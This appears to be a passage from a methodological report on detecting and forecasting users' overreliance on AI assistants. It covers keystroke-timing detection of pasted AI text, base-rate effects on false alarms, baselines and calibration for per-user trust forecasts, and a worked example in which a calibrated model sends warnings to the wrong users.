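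Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, examined how much the timing of typing and pasting reveals about AI use. They used records of 1,447 writing sessions and 219 programming traces, and simulated people who pasted in almost an entire piece of work and then edited it lightly. Their classifier detected the simulated cases almost perfectly and wrongly flagged only one real writing session. But it was trained and tested on the same kind of simulation, and it was much worse at distinguishing ordinary AI use from work with little or no AI. Writers kept 93% of the characters they accepted from the AI. This text arrived in bursts averaging 68 characters, compared with 36 for their own typing, but the AI's bursts were larger than nearly all of the writer's own in only 19% of sessions. Timing also can't distinguish a writer who accepts such suggestions uncritically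 from one who has judged them carefully. Overreliance that builds up one sentence at a time would therefore be hard to detect this way.

False alarms also matter more when the behaviour is rare. In the same data, a simple rule that flagged any burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of simulated cases and wrongly flagged 1.7% of real sessions. If one session in 100 involved wholesale pasting, only 37% of the rule's flags would be correct.

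### Testing the forecast on new users

A test should resemble the intended use, as *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) argues for medical predictions. If a developer wants to forecast the behaviour of new users, all of a person's data should be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model can do well by recognizing people it has already seen. In seven sets of repeated health reports, Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, found that splitting a person's data between the two sets made models look better than they were. If the developer will have Ana's earlier data, the model should be trained on her early answers and tested on her later ones, preferably with an update to the assistant in between.

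The forecast also has to beat simple alternatives:

| Baseline | What it predicts for Ana | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | The average of everyone else | It can tell users or moments apart |
| Constant trust | Her own average so far | It can tell when her trust changes |
| Last report | Whatever she reported last | It can predict a change before she reports it |
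| Past acceptance | The share of answers she has accepted so far | It can tell which answers she will accept |

Predicting the average across all users is the easiest baseline to beat and the least informative. In *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017) found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed on predicting mood and stress used this kind of baseline. But for some mood measures, guessing each person's own average explained over 80% of the variation. They recommend calculating "user lift" for each person separately, which is the error from guessing that person's own average minus the model's error. If guessing Ana's average trust rating is off by 9 points and the model is off by 7, her lift is 2 points. A forecast with no lift might still identify users who trust the assistant too much, but a developer can't use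 it to decide when to warn them.

A forecast that repeats the user's last report can be even harder to beat. Allgaier and Pryss found that this approach sometimes did better than machine learning. In the delegation experiment, it would have been exactly right about two-thirds of the time. Biswas and colleagues also distinguish between models that use the starting belief and the outcomes to predict a whole series of beliefs and models that are given the person's latest report before each prediction. A developer who won't have regular reports should test the forecast without them.

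A person's past behaviour is a strong baseline for deciding when to warn them. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) found in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that people's overreliance rates stayed stable throughout a study but were only marginally related to personality. Observing how a user handles a few answers the developer knows are wrong may therefore be more useful than giving them a personality test.

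Since a warning depends on a probability, the forecast should also be calibrated. Users should accept about 70% of the answers to which the model gives a 70% chance of acceptance. Scoring individual forecasts complements calibration by penalizing confident mistakes. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did. If a model gives acceptance a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11 when the person accepts and 2.30 when she rejects.

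### A good forecast that warns the wrong people

Good calibration and a good overall score aren't enough for deciding when to warn the user. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 answers given to new users, 900 right and 100 wrong. Half of the answers go to users who know the subject and read closely, and half go to users who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The model uses only how often each group has accepted answers in the past.

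| | Close readers | Users who can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted acceptance of every answer | 90% | 80% |
| Actual acceptance, all answers | 450 of 500 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Actual acceptance, right answers | 440 of 450 (98%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| Actual acceptance, wrong answers | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, its average squared error is 0.125, slightly lower than the 0.128 from always predicting the overall acceptance rate of 85%. On wrong answers alone, its error is 0.405, higher than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

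The practical result is worse than a developer would expect from the scores. If the developer warns the users with the highest predicted reliance, the warnings go to the close readers, who account for only 10 of the 50 wrong answers that users accept. The other group accepts the remaining 40 and gets no warnings. Adding data on whether people edited what they pasted might let the developer distinguish the groups, but the improvement would be visible only if the developer scored the model's predictions separately for right and wrong answers.

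Separate scores require enough wrong answers. A developer needs about 96 wrong answers to estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, which means collecting about 1,900 answers from an assistant that is right 95% of the time. The number is higher if each person contributes several answers, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Planting errors, as Liu and colleagues did, is quicker, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Raees and Papangelis add that studies often ignore task difficulty, which can change how people use AI advice. A forecast tested on easy questions may therefore fail on hard ones.

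Even if a forecast is accurate, a warning based on it may not help. To test whether it does, the developer can randomly choose which flagged moments get a warning, and show another group of users the same number of warnings at random times. The comparison should measure how many wrong answers people accept, how many right answers they reject and how much time they spend, since whether a warning is useful depends on all three.
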